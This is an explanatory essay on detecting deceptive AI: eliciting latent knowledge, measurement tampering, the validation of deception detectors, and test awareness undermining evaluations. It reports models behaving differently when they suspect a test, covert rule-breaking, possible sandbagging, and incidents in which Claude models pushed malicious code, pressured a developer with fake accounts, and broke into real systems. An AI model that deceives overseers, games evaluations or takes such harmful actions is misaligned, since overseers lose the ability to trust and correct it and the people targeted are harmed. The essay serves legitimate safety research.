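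In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system operates the vault's doors and machinery, and its owners can see inside only through a camera. One part of the system, the predictor, forecasts what the camera would show after any sequence of actions. Another part searches for a sequence after which the camera would show the diamond.

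Some of those sequences keep thieves out, while others let thieves take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. The search doesn't favor the first kind, because both look equally good on camera. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, a short summary of the problem, applies the same reasoning to any plan that people select for how its results will look on cameras and other sensors. Even if nobody wants to deceive the owners, a search for good-looking footage can find a way to tamper with the camera, just as a burglar can.

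To forecast the picture correctly, the predictor probably has to represent the fact that something is covering the lens. The owners want that information, so they train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal calculations and answer the question "Is the diamond in the vault?" For each training case, a person looks at the footage and writes down an answer, and training adjusts the reporter until its answers match the person's.

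The owners want an honest reporter, which passes on the predictor's information about the diamond. They may instead get one that bases its answers on what the camera will show.

| Training case | Answer from the footage | Honest reporter | Reporter that predicts the camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diamond there, camera sound | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Diamond gone, camera sound | No | No | No |
| Diamond gone, camera shows it anyway | Yes | No | Yes |

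Suppose there are 10,000 training cases, and the footage is misleading in 20 of them. The honest reporter is marked wrong on those 20 and the other reporter on none, so training favors the other. If the owners manage to find and discard all 20, both reporters match every remaining answer. The likelihood ratio is then 1, as it was for the vault alarm's 59 successful tests. The reporters will first disagree when the camera shows a diamond that is no longer there.

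The owners could also stage some tampering and supply the correct answer. That would rule out a reporter that simply follows the camera, but not one that predicts what a well-informed person would conclude. Such a reporter would still be wrong about any trick that people can't recognize, and Christiano and colleagues worry most about those tricks. For each training method they considered, they looked for a case in which it would produce the wrong reporter. One method was to favor simple reporters, in the hope that reading off the predictor's answer is simpler than imitating a human judge. But if the predictor represents the world in unfamiliar terms, translating them could be more complicated than imitating the judge.

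This standard is strict, because a method fails if anyone can describe a plausible case that defeats it. Real systems might still learn to report honestly most of the time, but experiments would have to test that.

### Tampering with known answers

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (2023) presented four text-based tests of this question. Each case included several measurements of whether an outcome had occurred, and in some cases every measurement was positive even though it had not. In one test, the outcome was that a program worked correctly, and the measurements were the results of a few trial runs. The tampered cases were programs that worked only on those runs.

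A detector had access to a language model that could predict the measurements and to a small set of cases known to be free of tampering. It had to sort the cases in which every measurement was positive into real successes and fakes. The researchers had built the cases, so they could check every answer.

Several techniques beat simple baselines on most of the four tests, but none did as well as possible. Some learned from cases where the measurements disagreed, because tampering that only partly succeeds can leave one sensor positive and another negative. If an adversary's tampering always fully succeeded, these techniques would have no such cases to learn from.

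These results are three years old and come from language models far smaller than today's. The tampering was also part of the data, rather than something a system came up with in pursuit of a goal. The paper recommended training a system to act and measuring directly how often it actually succeeded. Much of the later research was on the related question of whether a detector can tell from a language model's internal activity that the model is trying to deceive someone.

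### Examples that someone can vouch for

Researchers need examples of real deception to measure a deception detector's hit rate, and examples of real honesty to measure its false alarm rate. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that researchers don't have these examples. The detector is supposed to catch strategic deception, which is a systematic attempt to cause a false belief to achieve some outcome. To label a transcript as strategic deception, a researcher has to know what the model believed and what it was trying to achieve.

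Smith and colleagues at Google DeepMind borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect deceives predators by its shape and can't stop doing so. A dog that wants to play in the garden may whine at the door as if it needed the toilet, perhaps only because whining has worked before. A poker player bluffs because of what she thinks her opponent will conclude. To distinguish a learned habit like the dog's from reasoning like the poker player's, an experimenter can check whether the behavior changes when the victim is plainly skeptical. A dog that keeps whining at an owner who no longer believes it has probably just learned a habit.

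Researchers have trained language models to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice, or to misbehave whenever a certain phrase appears. The experimenters know that these models will produce falsehoods on cue. But the behavior may be closer to a dog's conditioned response than to a poker player's deliberate bluff, and a detector that recognizes one may miss the other.

Role-play causes a second difficulty. Ordinary language models rarely deceive people unprompted, so experimenters often give them a part in a story. In one widely used honesty test, experimenters tell the model that it is a secret service agent guarding a hidden facility under the White House. If the model then conceals the facility, it may be trying to create a false belief or just playing the part.

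A prompt can also change what a model seems to believe. Suppose a model says in one conversation that a bridge is open, then reads an invented news report in another conversation and says the bridge is closed. A researcher comparing the two answers might count the second as a lie, although the model may have been honest both times.

Role-play labeled as deception can greatly inflate a detector's measured hit rate. Suppose a researcher tests a detector on 100 transcripts labeled deceptive, of which 90 are role-play and 10 are strategic deception. The detector flags 95% of the role-play and 30% of the strategic deception, so its measured hit rate is about 89%. If its false alarm rate is 2%, the absence of a flag would seem to divide the odds of deception by 8.5. For strategic deception it divides them by only 1.4, and nobody can discover this without knowing which ten transcripts were strategic.

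Smith and colleagues consider several ways around the problem. A detector could look for statements the model believes are false, whatever the model's purpose in making them, but researchers would still need to know what the model believes. Researchers could train models to be deceptive, but the Alice example shows that they can know what a model was trained to do without knowing why it does it. They could also collect cases from ordinary use, though these have drawbacks too.

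The most practical suggestion is to take the labels from the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Smith and colleagues thought this was sound for the models of 2025 but doubted that it would remain a complete solution, and the reasons for doubt have since grown. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), found that many of the properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening. According to a Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes, without writing out any working. For earlier models the figure was about six minutes. Researchers can infer less from innocent-looking written reasoning as models become able to do more without writing anything down.

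A more optimistic reply is that detectors trained on simple deception may also work on complicated deception, since machine learning has often generalized in this way. Smith and colleagues accept that it might. Their objection is that nobody can confirm it without some examples of the complicated kind. They also think that a detector with any signal at all could be useful, for instance to pick out suspicious reasoning for closer study. This seems right, but it supports acting on the detector's alarms more than it supports relying on its silences. Henry (2026), in *Whatever the Odds*, quotes Nanda drawing the same distinction about interpretability, the study of models' internal workings. He is optimistic that it can "*demonstrate* misalignment, but failure to do so tells us little". (A misaligned system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend.)

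### Awareness of being tested

Testing a model's behavior does not require interpreting its internal workings, but the model may behave differently because it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026), which evaluates AI systems, warns that a system that can deceive and is aware of being evaluated could appear benign during the evaluation and act differently in use.

AI models now commonly recognise that they may be in a test. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that in one of the institute's tests, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. According to 凤凰网, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading that reasoning.

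The 96% does not mean that the model was misaligned, or even that it would have acted differently otherwise. A well-behaved model might notice a test and carry on as usual. The figure matters because it limits what good behavior can prove. Suppose that an aligned model never misbehaves, and that a misaligned one misbehaves in 60% of scenarios if it suspects nothing but never if it suspects a test. If it never suspects a test, one clean scenario divides the odds of misalignment by 2.5. If it suspects one 96% of the time, the chance of a clean scenario is

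0.96 + 0.04 × 0.40 = 0.976

and the odds fall by a factor of only 1.02. A hundred clean scenarios would divide them by about 11, provided that the suspicion came and went at random. If the model instead recognized a test whenever the scenario offered a serious temptation, a hundred would be worth no more than one. The remaining 4% may also include cases in which the model suspected a test and didn't write it down.

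Experimenters can measure the effect of test awareness by changing it. *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025) summarizes a study in which researchers trained OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini to avoid covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule. When the researchers removed signs of test awareness from a model's written reasoning, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When they added such signs, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. The editing itself might have changed the models' behavior, but this explanation is less likely because the two edits moved the rate in opposite directions. In that experiment, an ordinary test would have found covert actions at only a little more than half the rate seen when signs of awareness were removed.

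The training also raised the share of cases in which o4-mini mentioned being tested from 0.9% to 5.5%, so some of its improvement may have come from recognizing tests. The same uncertainty affects a more recent comparison. In July 2026, during a UK AISI test, Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its developer. Newer Claude models behaved better when the institute tested them in similar conditions. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement between the institute and Anthropic about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

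An alarm loses much less of its value. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) advise against dismissing misbehavior in a test because the model thought that nothing in it was real. In their replays of the July test, Mythos 5 often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people.

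A model can also mistakenly believe that it is in a test, and if it behaves badly when it believes this, it can do real harm. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them on the open internet.

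Apollo Research wants outside evaluators to have access to models' internal workings, so that they can look for awareness of being tested that a model doesn't put into words. That would give them evidence other than behavior. But a detector of unspoken awareness also needs validating, and it is hard to find cases in which a model is known to suspect a test without saying so.

### What repetition can and cannot establish

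A tester can run an AI model a thousand times from the same starting point, changing one detail at a time, and the model will not remember earlier runs. This let Järviniemi and colleagues compare what Mythos 5 did with what it said about the same situation when asked separately. The CIA, by contrast, could not question Nosenko again as he had been before his confinement, and German officers could not have rerun Garbo's career with a different controller in Madrid.

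Repeating a test shows how a model behaves in the situations that the tester thought of. If a model misbehaves in one of every 10,000 kinds of situation, 1,000 scenarios picked at random will miss it about 90% of the time, however often the tester repeats each one. UK AISI has said that awareness of being evaluated and the limited number of scenarios both restrict what the results of its own sabotage tests show.

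A high pass rate also doesn't show how sensitive the test is. *Calibrating alignment evals*, a forum post, asks how small a misalignment a test with a 97% pass rate could have detected. Developers can partly answer this by training a model to misbehave to a known degree and checking whether the test detects it. However, this measures the detection rate only for planted misbehavior, which may be easier to detect than misbehavior that arises on its own. Challenge tests on radiation detectors have the same limitation.

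A search of past records can find behavior in situations that no tester designed, if it covers those situations. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the four break-ins. It missed the fourth because it had left out a set of transcripts from runs that turned out to have internet access. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that the first stage flagged. This search found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. The larger search is much better evidence, but the reviewer was from the same model family as the models under investigation. If Claude models tend to misjudge the same behavior as harmless, a second reviewer from another developer would add more than another review by Claude.

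### METR's review of a low-risk finding

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) concluded that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. One of its main claims is that severe, pervasive, unnoticed misalignment is "very unlikely". It supports this claim with four arguments, based on experience with earlier models, experience with adversarially designed training, the current models' training, and an assessment of the current models' alignment. Anthropic judges that each argument alone shows only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely".

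Combining weaker arguments into a stronger one is reasonable if they can't all fail for the same reason. Suppose each of the four arguments divides the odds of misalignment by 3. If they are independent, they divide the odds by 81 in total. But if there is a 10% chance that a misaligned model would look good on all four for the same reason, the chance of four good results rises to 0.10 + 0.90/81, or 11%, and the arguments divide the odds by only 9. The argument from how the developers trained the models is probably the least exposed to a shared failure, because it depends less on how the models behave when somebody is watching. Anthropic lists as one of the report's limitations that models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes.

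METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, assessed this part of the report in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed that the risk was probably low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk.

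If Anthropic's methods would usually report a low risk even when the risk is high, its finding should change readers' beliefs only slightly. Suppose the methods would report a low risk 95% of the time when the risk is low and 80% of the time when it is high. The finding then multiplies the odds of a high risk by 0.84, so a reader who had put the probability of a high risk at 20% would lower it to about 17%. METR agrees with Anthropic's conclusion but reached it by a different route, so its agreement is not a further endorsement of Anthropic's methods.

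The argument that a model is safe because it lacks certain abilities is less vulnerable to a deceptive model, since a model that cannot carry out a plan is harmless in that respect whatever its goals. But a model could hide its abilities by underperforming on purpose. *METR's Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes two checks for this on OpenAI's GPT-5. An AI review of the model's reasoning helped METR judge that it was unlikely to be doing this, and OpenAI answered an "assurance checklist" that made METR more confident in its measurements. GPT-5 could not influence OpenAI's answers, although OpenAI had an interest in giving reassuring ones.

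Jurkovic and colleagues, who wrote METR's review, called it relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples missing from the public version led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. Anthropic also had the right to veto or redact the review. It made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions, so readers can give this review nearly full weight. The veto matters more for reviews that are never published, because outsiders can't tell whether there were any.

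An argument from limited capability also has to be made again for each stronger model, and the same doubts about the tests still apply. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to undermine human control. Companies publish results on alignment benchmarks, but she finds it hard to tell whether training has simply taught the models to do well on them. When Cotra and two coauthors described the diamond and the camera in 2021, the reporter that learned to match its training answers was still hypothetical.
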